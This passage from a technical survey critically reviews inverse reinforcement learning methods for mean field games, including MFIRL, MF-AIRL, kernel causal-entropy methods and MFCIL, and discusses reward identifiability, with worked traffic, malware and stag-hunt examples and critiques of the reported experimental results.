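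The theorem also covers only the version with exact best responses. Chen and colleagues ran the Boltzmann version with β = 1, and the two versions can give different estimates even with unlimited data. In the two-road example, the Boltzmann version's score is highest at θ ≈ 0.66. At the true θ of 1, the roads are equally good and the Boltzmann policy splits drivers evenly, but 60 per cent of the demonstrators took the first road, so the learner scores higher with a θ that makes that road slightly better than it is. With β = 10, the estimate would be about 0.97. The error matters most when the rewards of different actions are close together.

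As a useful side effect, the Boltzmann policy discourages a constant reward. Under a constant reward, the policy chooses actions at random, and the gradient then pushes the reward towards what the demonstrators did, unless random choices would produce the same pattern as the demonstrations. On the two roads, a constant reward scores zero, while the best available score is about 0.01. So the algorithm that Chen and colleagues ran avoids the most obvious wrong answer, but their theorem doesn't explain why or guarantee that the algorithm finds the right one.

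Even the true reward might not give a single prediction, because a game can have several equilibria. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) names this as a practical limit of MFIRL.

### Five small games

Chen and colleagues tested MFIRL against population-level IRL on five games, each with 100 agents and 50 steps. Both methods used the same neural network design, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They learned from between one and ten game plays, and each experiment was repeated ten times. In the formulas below, m is the average state of the population, and a is 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't.

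- In INVEST, firms decide whether to pay to improve a product whose quality s runs from 0 to 9. The reward is 0.03s − 0.2m − 0.2a.
- In MALWARE, s is a machine's level of infection, also from 0 to 9. It tends to get worse until the owner pays to reset it to zero. The reward is −(0.2 + m)s/10 − 0.5a.
- In VIRUS, healthy people choose between going out and keeping their distance. Being infected costs 1 per step and distancing is supposed to cost 0.5.
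- Rock-paper-scissors and Left-Right are the games described in the previous section.

The demonstrators in INVEST, MALWARE and rock-paper-scissors were meant to be selfish agents in a Nash equilibrium. Those in VIRUS and Left-Right followed a policy trained to maximise the societal reward.

INVEST and MALWARE are good tests of the bias in population-level IRL because private and social interests conflict in both. In INVEST, a firm gains 0.03 per step from one more unit of quality, but if all firms improve by one unit, each loses 0.17. Selfish firms invest anyway, so a population-level learner has to infer that investment is good for the industry. The −0.2m term affects every firm's reward but no firm's decision, so it can't be inferred from the demonstrations. In MALWARE, by contrast, selfish owners reset their machines too rarely because they ignore the benefit to other owners.

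Chen and colleagues report that, with the original transition functions, MFIRL came close to the demonstrators in all three selfish games, while population-level IRL deviated more. Both methods did well in the two cooperative games, but MFIRL needed fewer plays.

They then changed the transition functions and tested the rewards learned from ten plays. For example, infections in MALWARE got worse faster, and a fifth of the moves in rock-paper-scissors and Left-Right became random. They computed the social optimum under each learned reward and compared it with the one under the true reward. They used social optima because these are more likely than equilibria to be unique. Policy deviation is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two policies over all states and steps, and it is zero if the policies are identical. Return is the total reward that the policy computed from the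 learned reward earns under the true reward function.

| Game | Policy deviation: MFIRL | Policy deviation: population-level | Return: true optimum | Return: MFIRL | Return: population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVEST | 0.305 | 1.130 | −35.051 | −35.542 | −35.917 |
| MALWARE | 0.411 | 1.466 | −18.055 | −18.519 | −19.151 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.089 | 7.550 | 94.274 | 93.578 | 93.212 |
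| VIRUS | 1.544 | 1.892 | −1.167 | −1.614 | −1.553 |
| Left-Right | 0.683 | 0.734 | −0.518 | −0.563 | −0.547 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that MFIRL makes much smaller errors in the non-cooperative games. This holds for INVEST and MALWARE, where its policy deviation is less than a third of the other method's. In rock-paper-scissors the difference is only 6 per cent, which could easily be due to chance given how much the ten runs varied.

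The returns differ much less than the policies. In INVEST, MFIRL's return is 1.4 per cent below the true optimum and population-level IRL's is 2.5 per cent below. In MALWARE, the shortfalls are 2.6 and 6.1 per cent, respectively. Population-level IRL has the higher return in VIRUS and Left-Right, although those differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

It isn't clear how much of MFIRL's advantage in INVEST and MALWARE comes from avoiding the bias and how much from having more samples. After ten plays, MFIRL had 1,000 recordings and population-level IRL had ten samples. A biased objective should lead to similar errors in every run, while a shortage of data should make the errors vary. In INVEST the population-level errors were fairly consistent (1.130 ± 0.334), which suggests bias. In MALWARE they varied widely (1.466 ± 1.322), so a shortage of data probably contributed.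 Giving population-level IRL 1,000 plays would help separate the two explanations, because more data would not remove the bias.

The rock-paper-scissors result has a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues say they computed the selfish demonstrators' policy by alternating between best responses and flows until the flow stopped changing, but in this game it never stops. If the crowd starts evenly divided, the best response is scissors. The best response to a crowd playing only scissors is rock, then paper against rock, and then scissors again against paper. The procedure as described can't have produced an equilibrium, so it is unclear what policy the demonstrators followed.

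The reported returns for this game don't fit its rules either. The average reward reaches its maximum of 1 per step when half the agents play paper and half play scissors. The average return over 50 steps therefore can't exceed 50, but all the reported returns are above 93.

VIRUS has a similar puzzle. Half the population is infected at the start, and at most 30 per cent of infected people recover at each step. If nobody else catches the virus and the first step doesn't count, the undiscounted penalty for infection adds up to 0.35/0.3 ≈ 1.167, which matches the reported optimum. Distancing therefore apparently carried no penalty. (The reward formula in the paper's appendix attaches the distancing penalty to a state that doesn't exist.) If so, selfish people would keep their distance too, and the social optimum would also be an equilibrium.

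The same is true of Left-Right, where selfish and cooperative agents both split evenly, so neither game tests whether MFIRL can learn from cooperative agents who act against their own interests. In general it can't, because it treats their choices as selfish. If a planner sent the optimal 30 per cent of drivers down the first road, MFIRL would solve −0.3θ = −0.6 and infer θ = 2, twice the true value. Chen and colleagues' claim that MFIRL works for both kinds of agents therefore holds only where the social optimum is also an equilibrium.

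### Two armies

The last test is a battle game in which two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent loses 0.005 for each move and 0.1 for attacking an empty square. It gains 0.2 for hitting an opponent and 5 for killing one, and it loses 1 when it is hit or killed.

The last penalty is unusually large. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the default as 0.1, and *SCoUT* (2026) also lists a penalty of 0.1 for dying. An agent that lands one hit and takes one gains 0.1 under the usual rules but loses 0.8 under Chen and colleagues' rules.

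The usual rewards don't depend on the mean field, so Chen and colleagues added a term that does. An agent that attacks an opponent loses 0.1 times its average distance from its teammates, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The idea is that attacking is safer with teammates nearby. But 64 agents take up so much space that even one at the centre of a tightly packed army would be more than 3.7 steps from its teammates on average, so an attack would lose it more than 0.37 and earn it only 0.2. While the army is intact, hitting an opponent always loses reward unless it leads to a kill.

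The experiments used two versions of the game. In the mixed version, each agent receives its own reward. Teammates share an interest in defeating the enemy, but they compete for kills because only one of them gets the 5 points. In the cooperative version, each agent receives the average reward of its army, so a kill is worth about 0.08 points to everyone on the team. The armies remain enemies in both versions.

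A standard mean field game has only one population, so a game with two armies doesn't fit directly. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a way to make it fit by giving each army its own mean field and treating the opposing army's distribution as a fixed input to the rewards and transitions. The opponents are then part of the environment, like terrain. This works for explaining a recorded battle, but predictions about new tactics would hold only if the enemy didn't adapt to them.

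Chen and colleagues trained the demonstrators with MADDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that evaluates each agent's actions in light of everyone else's. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had left MADDPG out of its battle experiments because the algorithm can't handle a changing number of agents, and agents die in battle. A variant of MADDPG had also learned poorly with hundreds of agents in another game. Chen and colleagues got around the changing number of agents by treating a dead agent's variables as empty. They report the demonstrators' returns but not their exploitability, so it isn't known how close the demonstrators were to the equilibrium that MFIRL assumes.

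Averaged over ten runs, MFIRL was more accurate than population-level IRL in the mixed version and needed fewer plays in both versions. As in the small games, MFIRL had far more samples, with 64 from each army for every one that population-level IRL received. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test with changed transition functions, so the battle game provides no evidence that the learned rewards carry over to new conditions.

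## What if the demonstrators are noisy or the shape of the reward is unknown?

MFIRL's theory assumes that agents always choose a best response. Maximum-entropy methods instead assume that agents choose better actions with higher probability, which also prevents a constant reward from fitting every set of demonstrations. Like MFIRL, the methods below assume that all agents share one reward function r(s, a, μ).

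### The least committed policy

Suppose a commuter can take three routes, with delays of 0, 10 and 20 minutes, and an observer knows only that the average delay is 5 minutes. Taking the fastest route on 75 per cent of days and the slowest on the rest would fit this average, but it would mean the commuter never takes the middle route, which nothing in the data suggests.

The maximum-entropy principle, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to IRL in 2008, selects the policy with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those that fit the demonstrations. Here, that policy takes the three routes on 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent of days. These probabilities are proportional to exp(−0.083 × delay), so the principle also yields a reward of −0.083 per minute of delay.

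In general, let φ be a list of features, such as minutes lost and tolls paid. The least committed policy that matches the features' observed averages has probabilities proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ is a list of weights. The slope of the log-likelihood in θ is the observed average of φ minus the predicted average, which is zero when the two match. Finding the least committed policy is therefore the same as fitting θ by maximum likelihood.

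In a mean field game, θ also affects the crowd, so each new θ would require computing a new equilibrium. Like MFIRL, the methods below avoid this by using the crowd recorded in the demonstrations.

### Equilibrium with noise

Chen and colleagues designed Mean-Field Adversarial IRL (MF-AIRL) for agents who sometimes settle for a satisfactory action. Each agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness:

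J̃(μ, π) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) + β H(πₜ(· | sₜ))]

H is the entropy of the agent's choice and β is the temperature. An entropy-regularised equilibrium is a mean field Nash equilibrium with J̃ in place of the plain reward. It is the version of quantal response in which agents value randomness for its own sake. MF-AIRL assumes this equilibrium is unique, which is true if β is large enough relative to the rewards.

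In the two-road game, where the true congestion weight θ is 1, a temperature of 1 puts 52 per cent of drivers on the first road instead of 60. A learner that assumed perfect choices would infer θ = 0.6/0.52 ≈ 1.15, while one that modelled the noise correctly would infer 1.

Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the temperature β by that constant, so Chen and colleagues set β to 1. If the demonstrators' actual temperature is 0.1, the learned rewards are ten times too large but imply the same behaviour.

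To fit the reward, Chen and colleagues approximate the probability of a path as proportional to e^R times the probability of its random transitions, where R is the path's total reward. This works if transitions involve no chance. Otherwise, it overstates the probability of lucky outcomes, as if the agent could choose them. Suppose a safe road gives 0 and a risky road gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent with β = 1 takes each road half the time, so 25 per cent of trips earn +1, but the approximation gives 53 per cent.

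Their consistency theorem shows that, with unlimited independent recordings, one solution of the fitting equation maximises this approximate likelihood. As with MFIRL, the theorem does not rule out other solutions.

### Training against a classifier

Like the population-level method of Yang and colleagues, MF-AIRL uses simulated paths to estimate the sum over all possible paths in the likelihood. It adapts a single-agent method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, and works as follows:

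1. Estimate the mean field flow from the recordings, as MFIRL does.
2. Simulate paths with the current policy, holding the crowd at this estimate.
3. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrators' steps from the simulated ones.
4. Improve the policy against the discriminator, working backwards from the last step, and return to step 2.

The discriminator's estimate that a step came from a demonstrator is

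D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a, μ)) / [exp(f(s, a, μ)) + π(a | s)]

The learner already has π, so it only has to fit f. The policy's objective is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. This is the same trade-off between reward and randomness that the demonstrators face.

If training succeeds, the simulated steps look just like the demonstrators' and the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. This requires f = log π. In the two-road example, f would be log 0.52 ≈ −0.654 for the first road and log 0.48 ≈ −0.734 for the second. The true rewards are −0.52 and −0.6. Both estimates are too low by 0.134, but the estimated difference in reward between the roads is correct.

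In longer games, f mixes an action's immediate reward with its effect on later rewards. Chen and colleagues try to separate them by writing

f = r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) + g(sₜ₊₁, μₜ₊₁) − g(sₜ, μₜ)

The g terms are a form of potential-based shaping, a change to the reward that leaves optimal behaviour the same. They cancel along any path, except for the first and the last. The agent can't change the first, so its choices stay the same as long as the last has the same value wherever the path ends. The algorithm learns r and g together and returns r.

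Because simulated paths follow the game's actual transitions, a successful run of the adversarial algorithm reproduces the demonstrators' policy despite the problem with luck. But the theorem doesn't show that training will succeed.

### Results with imperfect demonstrators

Chen and colleagues reused the five games from their tests of MFIRL, but drew the demonstrations from noisy equilibria with β = 1. They learned rewards from 100 recordings, changed the transition functions and computed a new equilibrium under the true reward. They compared the new demonstrators' policy with the best response to the new crowd under each learned reward. A better learned reward gives a lower policy deviation and returns closer to the demonstrators'.

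| Game | Deviation: MF-AIRL | Deviation: MFIRL | Deviation: population-level | Return: demonstrators | Return: MF-AIRL | Return: MFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVEST | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 | −35.87 | −35.19 | −35.92 |
| MALWARE | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 | −18.90 | −18.49 | −18.82 |
| VIRUS | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 | −1.24 | −1.71 | −2.16 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 | 93.16 | 93.36 | 91.28 |
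| Left-Right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.64 | −1.70 | −1.93 |

MF-AIRL has the lowest policy deviation in every game, though its lead over MFIRL is large only in INVEST. But in INVEST and MALWARE, MFIRL's return is closer to the demonstrators' than MF-AIRL's is, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' conclusion that MF-AIRL did better on all tasks.

The MF-AIRL paper credits the shaping term for part of the improvement, but MFIRL lacks both that term and MF-AIRL's noise model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The demonstrators also made exactly the kind of errors MF-AIRL assumes. Real drivers may err in other ways, such as by sticking to a familiar route.

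In a further experiment at lower temperatures, MFIRL had lower policy deviation than MF-AIRL in all five games when the demonstrators were perfect (β = 0), but higher deviation in all five at β = 0.1. The theory predicts this, because no finite reward makes MF-AIRL's agents choose perfectly.

But some of the reported numbers may come from a different experiment. After rounding, MF-AIRL's five policy deviations at β = 0.1 equal the five that the earlier MFIRL paper reported for its own method in a test with changed transitions. The demonstrators' five returns at β = 0 also match the returns of the true social optimum in that test. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the MF-AIRL experiment is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

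Chen and colleagues describe all these tests as measuring reward recovery, but they compare policies and returns, not the rewards themselves.

### A crowd that stays the same

Berkay Anahtarci, Can Deha Kariksiz and Naci Saldi study populations whose distribution μᴱ no longer changes, such as traffic with a steady share of drivers at each level of congestion. They avoid the problem with the risky road by using causal entropy, which lets an action depend on the past but not on future chance events.

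Their method maximises the policy's entropy subject to two constraints:

- **The policy must reproduce the crowd.** If everyone follows π, the McKean–Vlasov equation must give μᴱ again at the next step.
- **The policy must match the demonstrators' features.** The expected discounted total of φ(s, a, μᴱ) must be the same under π as in the demonstrations.

A single-agent method needs only the matching of features.

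Their first paper on this problem, published in 2025, used a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. According to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, that first paper optimised over how often each state-action pair occurs instead of over policies. This makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and the first paper proved that gradient descent converges. Its numerical example was a discounted version of the malware game described below.

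### Rewards of unknown shape

A weighted sum works only if someone has chosen the right features. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi instead build the reward from a kernel k(z, z′), which measures how similar two situations are. A situation z consists of a state, an action and a crowd, and its reward is

h(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, zᵢ)

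where the zᵢ are reference situations and the αᵢ are weights to learn. Similar situations get similar rewards, but the function can otherwise take almost any shape.

The crowd constraint adds a term λ(s) for each state, which works like a bonus or penalty that keeps the population in place. For given α and λ, the policy comes from the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = λ(s) + h(s, a, μᴱ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, μᴱ) V(s′)

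V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) and π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The algorithm adjusts α and λ to raise the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The gradient is the difference between the demonstrators' features and the model's. With small enough steps, the gradient shrinks to zero, and any parameters that make it zero solve the original problem. The proof assumes that the transitions, μᴱ and the demonstrators' average features are known exactly, so it does not establish how many recordings a learner needs.

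The paper also treats games with a time limit, where the crowd and the reward can change at each step. In these games, likelihood fitting has the same solutions as the paper's alternative method, because the paper gives each step its own weights, and the log-likelihood is then exactly the negative of the objective that the alternative minimises. The paper nevertheless concludes that likelihood fitting fails in these games because it would match features only in total and not step by step. That would be true if every step shared one set of weights.

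### The traffic example

The numerical example has four levels of congestion and two routes. The demonstrators take the main road 85 per cent of the time in light traffic, then 70, 45 and 20 per cent as congestion rises. The kernel method reproduced this policy with an error of 0.10 per cent, compared with 11.60 per cent for a linear reward with separate terms for the state, the action and the crowd.

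The paper attributes the difference to the form of the linear reward, arguing that if the main road gets the same bonus in every state, drivers can't prefer it in light traffic and avoid it in heavy traffic. This argument ignores how a driver's choice affects the traffic they face next. A driver in heavy traffic who takes the main road is still in heavy traffic at the next step about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the alternative.

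A linear reward can reproduce the demonstrators' policy exactly. It gives a bonus of 1.44 for the main road and penalties of about 4.0, 7.0 and 9.3 for the three heavier traffic levels, relative to light traffic. The baseline may simply have stopped too early, because at its final gradient and step size, another 10,000 updates could have moved its parameters by up to 1.85.

The kernel method's success is also less informative than it looks, because its eight reference situations were the game's eight state-action pairs. The method could therefore assign a separate reward to each pair and fit any policy that sometimes uses both roads. The convergence guarantee also doesn't apply to this run, because it requires a step size of at most about 0.0003 in this game and the experiment used 0.003.

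The example doesn't quite satisfy the method's assumptions. The crowd isn't steady, because under the stated policy and transitions the share of drivers in heavy traffic would rise from 5 to 7.85 per cent in one step. The paper also specified the demonstrators' policy directly instead of deriving it from a reward, so there is no true reward to compare with the learned one.

### Long-run averages

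The same researchers, with Şevket Kaan Alkır, extended the approach in 2026 to agents who maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. This suits tasks such as maintaining a computer, where next year's failures matter as much as today's.

Without discounting, the usual proof that the Bellman equation has a single solution fails. For kernel rewards, the average-reward paper assumes that every action leads to certain states with at least some minimum probability. These minimum probabilities are the same whatever the agent does, so they can't affect the choice of action. Subtracting them leaves transition probabilities that add up to some κ below 1, and κ then serves as a discount factor in the proof.

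For linear rewards, the paper proves that the error in the parameters shrinks by at least a constant factor at each update, if the features and transitions vary enough across states and actions. For kernel rewards, it proves only that the gradient tends to zero.

The linear example is a malware game with ten severity levels, from 0 to 0.9. The reward is −0.1s − s·m − 0.4a, where s is the machine's severity, m is the average severity and a is 1 if the owner repairs the machine. An unrepaired machine is equally likely to end up at its current level or at any worse one. In equilibrium, owners repair at 0.5 and above. The learned policy repairs 86 per cent of machines at 0.5 and 11 per cent at 0.4. At every other level, it is closer to the demonstrators' policy than it is at these two.

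But the crowd constraint alone determines this policy. For example, the shares of machines at 0.4 and 0.5 are equal, which is possible only if every machine at 0.5 is repaired. Similar comparisons determine the policy at every other level. The method would have had to find the same policy whatever features the reward contained, so the result tests the optimiser rather than the reward.

The guarantee of fast convergence doesn't apply to this example either, because it requires 21 independent directions of variation and 20 state-action pairs allow at most 19.

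The kernel example concerns customers of two service providers. A customer's state is its current provider and its preferred one, and it can stay or switch. The true reward depends non-linearly on the providers' market shares and penalizes switching and using the less preferred provider. In equilibrium, only users of provider 2 who prefer provider 1 switch. After 80,000 updates, no action's probability was off by more than 6.5 percentage points, and the market under the learned policy was close to the original. As in the malware game, the reported errors are for the policy and the population, although here the true reward was available for comparison.

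### When a shared signal coordinates the crowd

All these methods assume that agents choose independently, given their own states. Navigation apps, news reports and traffic signals can break this assumption by influencing many people's choices at once.

In the earlier example of two messaging apps, a user of app A gets 2x if a share x of people use it, and a user of app B gets 1 − x. Suppose a popular account announces each day which app to use, choosing each half the time. Everyone follows, because nobody wants to be alone on the other app. Pooled across days, the data would show an even split. A learner that assumed a Nash equilibrium would then infer that both apps are equally attractive at x = ½, and so that A is worth x instead of 2x.

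In *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues model such behaviour as a correlated equilibrium. At each step, a mediator draws a signal z and recommends an action to each agent. Each agent sees its own recommendation but not z, and uses the recommendation to infer which signals were likely. The behaviour is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by replacing a recommended action with another. Every mean field Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the signal carries no information.

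Traffic is their main example, but a signal doesn't always make a difference there. In the two-road game, drivers would follow the mediator only if it always sent 60 per cent of them down the first road, as in the Nash equilibrium. If the split varied from day to day, drivers would on average do better by ignoring at least one of the two recommendations.

The MFCIL algorithm also trains a policy against a discriminator and estimates how often each signal occurs. It recovers policies but not rewards, because its discriminator is an ordinary classifier, whereas MF-AIRL's contains a reward term f. Once the imitation is perfect, the classifier outputs ½ everywhere and contains no information about what the agents want. MFCIL also needs recordings of the signals.

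MFCIL instead bounds how much an agent could gain, under the true reward, by deviating from the learned policy. The bound shrinks to zero as the imitation improves. For a given imitation error, it grows at most in proportion to T√T, where T is the length of the game, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by no more than about 2.8.

Zhao and colleagues tested MFCIL on Uber data for journeys between six places in London. Its log loss, which is lower for better predictions, ranged from 0.05 to 1.60 depending on the place. MFIRL and MF-AIRL scored between 4.5 and 12.5, much worse than the 1.79 from giving all six destinations equal probability.

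The missing signal can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues gave all the methods the signals as part of the state. Both baselines also did worse than chance in rock-paper-scissors, where the demonstrators followed a Nash equilibrium and there was no signal. MFIRL scored 7.13 and MF-AIRL 3.22, compared with 1.08 for MFCIL and 1.10 for a uniform guess. The baselines probably failed to train properly, so these results are weak evidence about the benefit of modelling coordination.

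In a tax simulation with 100 households, MFCIL's policy was also closer to the demonstrators' (a distance of 27.6) than the policies of MFIRL (33.1) and MF-AIRL (49.5).

### What each method assumes and guarantees

| Method | Demonstrators | Population and transitions | Reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-AIRL | Unique noisy equilibrium | Crowd can change over time; a simulator is enough | Neural network with a shaping term | With unlimited data, one solution maximises an approximate likelihood |
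| Causal entropy, linear | Mean field equilibrium | Steady crowd; known transitions | Weighted sum of known features | Convergence to the least committed matching policy; the rate for average rewards needs enough variation |
| Causal entropy, kernel | Mean field equilibrium | Steady crowd, or a time limit with a reward for each step; known transitions | Flexible function built from similarities | Gradient tends to zero |
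| MFCIL | Correlated equilibrium with recorded signals | Crowd depends on past signals; a simulator is enough | None learned | Bound on the gain from deviating |

MF-AIRL is the natural choice for noisy demonstrators and a changing population, although the evidence for it comes only from small simulated games. The causal-entropy methods have stronger proofs about optimisation. But those proofs assume perfect demonstrators whose average behaviour is known, so they don't establish how well the methods work with noisy demonstrators or limited data.

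### The same behaviour from different rewards

None of these guarantees ensures that the learned reward is the true one. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) explains the behaviour perfectly. With this reward, the soft value V is zero in every state, so the future never affects a choice and the soft Bellman equations return π itself.

In the traffic example, the reward log π and the linear reward with congestion penalties both reproduce the demonstrators' policy exactly. Suppose the city improves the main road, so that drivers in heavy traffic escape congestion just as easily on either route. Under the linear reward, the share of these drivers who take the main road rises from 20 to 81 per cent, because the routes then differ only by the bonus of 1.44. Under log π, it stays at 20 per cent.

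## How much of a reward can equilibrium behaviour reveal?

The reward log π and the linear reward explain the same traffic because they differ only by potential-based shaping, the kind of change that MF-AIRL's g terms make. Shaping assigns an arbitrary number v(s) to each state, then adds v(s) to the agent's reward in state s and subtracts γv(s′) when the agent moves to s′. With discounting, the amount subtracted on moving to s′ cancels the amount added there, so the agent's choices stay the same.

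### One agent

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that shaping is all that stays unknown about the reward of a noisy agent in a single environment. If the agent has policy π and temperature α, the rewards that explain its behaviour are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. Setting α = 1 and v = 0 gives log π. In the traffic example, four levels of congestion and two routes make eight unknown rewards. The policy supplies one number per level, which leaves four unknowns, the four values of v. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for situations that the agent never reaches are also undetermined.

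The theorem depends on noise in the agents' choices. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour shows only which action that is, and a constant reward fits any such behaviour. When choices are noisy, how often the agent takes an action also shows how much better that action is. For example, at a temperature of 1, someone who takes one of two routes on 73 per cent of days values it one unit more than the other, including its effect on later rewards.

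### A second environment

The shaping term contains the transition probabilities P, so two rewards that are equivalent in one environment usually predict different behaviour in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use this to show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if an observer sees noisy agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. The constant can't be identified from behaviour, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice.

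*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each state and action gives one linear equation in the values of the two potentials, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

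This test can be hard to pass. Suppose the city makes a change that improves the main road only in heavy traffic, and an observer records a driver before and after. The other route works as before at every level of congestion, so the two potentials must be equal. The improvement then adds only one equation for the four values of this shared potential, which leaves two unknowns besides the constant. The reward could be identified only if the city changed the main road's effect at three or more of the four levels.

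The environments can also differ only in the discount factor, which measures how patient the agents are. Two discount factors are enough only if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places. Rolland and colleagues found that their condition held in all 100 random environments they generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for a 100-square grid in which the agent's moves went astray at two different rates.

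It never holds if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions, however many environments there are. For example, a driver may like sunny days, but their choice of route doesn't affect the weather, so we can't infer from their behaviour how much they value sunshine. Similarly, one member of a large population can't affect the crowd, which is why nobody could infer the −0.2m term in INVEST.

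Such gaps don't always make predictions inaccurate. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger productivity shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the weights became exactly identifiable. This improvement comes from the assumption, so omitting a relevant feature would give a precise but wrong answer.

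A deadline can replace the second environment. Near the deadline, an agent's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards because little time remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the observer knows the final payoff and the actions are varied enough. In a mean field game with a deadline, the reward usually changes from step to step because the crowd does, so the result doesn't apply directly.

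### The stag hunt

With several players, the observer also has to work out how each player's reward depends on what the others do. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Till Freihaut and Giorgia Ramponi study the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. A list of rewards, one for each player, belongs to the set if

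Vⁱ(s; πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ Vⁱ(s; π̃ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy π̃ⁱ. Here πⁱ is player i's observed policy, π⁻ⁱ is everyone else's, and Vⁱ is the total reward that player i can expect.

These conditions compare the observed behaviour only with deviations by one player at a time. In the stag hunt, each of two hunters chooses between stag and hare. A stag is worth more than a hare, but catching it takes both hunters. If an observer sees both hunt stag, this shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. All three games in the table meet that condition.

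| One player's reward | Stag hunt | Stag always best | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts hare, other hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hunts stag, other hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Both stag; one stag and one hare |

In the stag hunt, the players need to coordinate. In the second game, each should hunt stag whatever the other does, so they have no coordination problem. The third game rewards a player for leaving the work to the other. An observer who learned the third game might predict that one player would hunt stag alone. Under the true rewards, both players would then get 0, and the one hunting hare could get 3 by hunting stag too.

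Freihaut and Ramponi measure this kind of error by the Nash imitation gap, the most any player could gain under the true reward by deviating alone from the learned policy. The gap is 3 in this example, but it can be much larger if a bad outcome lasts. They construct a game in which two players who fail to coordinate on the first move lose one unit of reward at every later step. A reward learned from one equilibrium can make that failure look like an equilibrium too, and the gap is then about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

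Single-agent IRL doesn't have this problem in the same form, because all optimal policies for a given reward earn the same total, whereas players can earn very different totals in different equilibria of the same game. Seeing every equilibrium would help, because also seeing both players hunt hare would have ruled out the second and third games. But a group usually settles into one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

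### Noise reveals an average

A noisy player sometimes tries the inferior action, so its choices contain more information. Suppose player 1 follows the policy μ and player 2 follows ν. In a quantal response equilibrium, player 1's rewards R satisfy

Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = α log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_b ν(b | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

The right-hand side has the same form as in the one-agent formula. The left-hand side is player 1's average reward for action a, weighted by how often player 2 takes each action b. Player 1 chooses before seeing player 2's action, so only this average affects the choice. A game with 5 actions per player has 25 rewards for player 1 in each state, but player 1's behaviour in that state gives only four independent numbers.

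An earlier version of the paper applies this to a noisy stag hunt. Player 1 hunts stag 78 per cent of the time and player 2 does so 89 per cent of the time. (The paper gives player 1's noise parameter as 0.5, but these figures match a temperature of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.) Call the rewards in the table's rows A, B, C and D, from top to bottom. If both players have the same rewards and the observer knows the temperatures, then

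0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58 (from player 1)

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14 (from player 2)

The solution is B − A ≈ −3 and D − C ≈ 1, as in the true game. The paper prints B − A as +3, an error that would make hare the better reply to stag. The four rewards remain unknown, since adding 5 to both A and B leaves B − A unchanged. Still, the two differences show that the players face a coordination problem.

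The paper concludes that noise rules out the other two games. But the conclusion depends on the players having different temperatures. If both had a temperature of 1, each would hunt stag 94 per cent of the time and the two equations would be identical:

0.94(A − B) − 0.06(D − C) = 2.76

The game in which stag is always best fits this perfectly if its rewards are multiplied by 1.42, and so does the free-riding game if its rewards are multiplied by 5.17.

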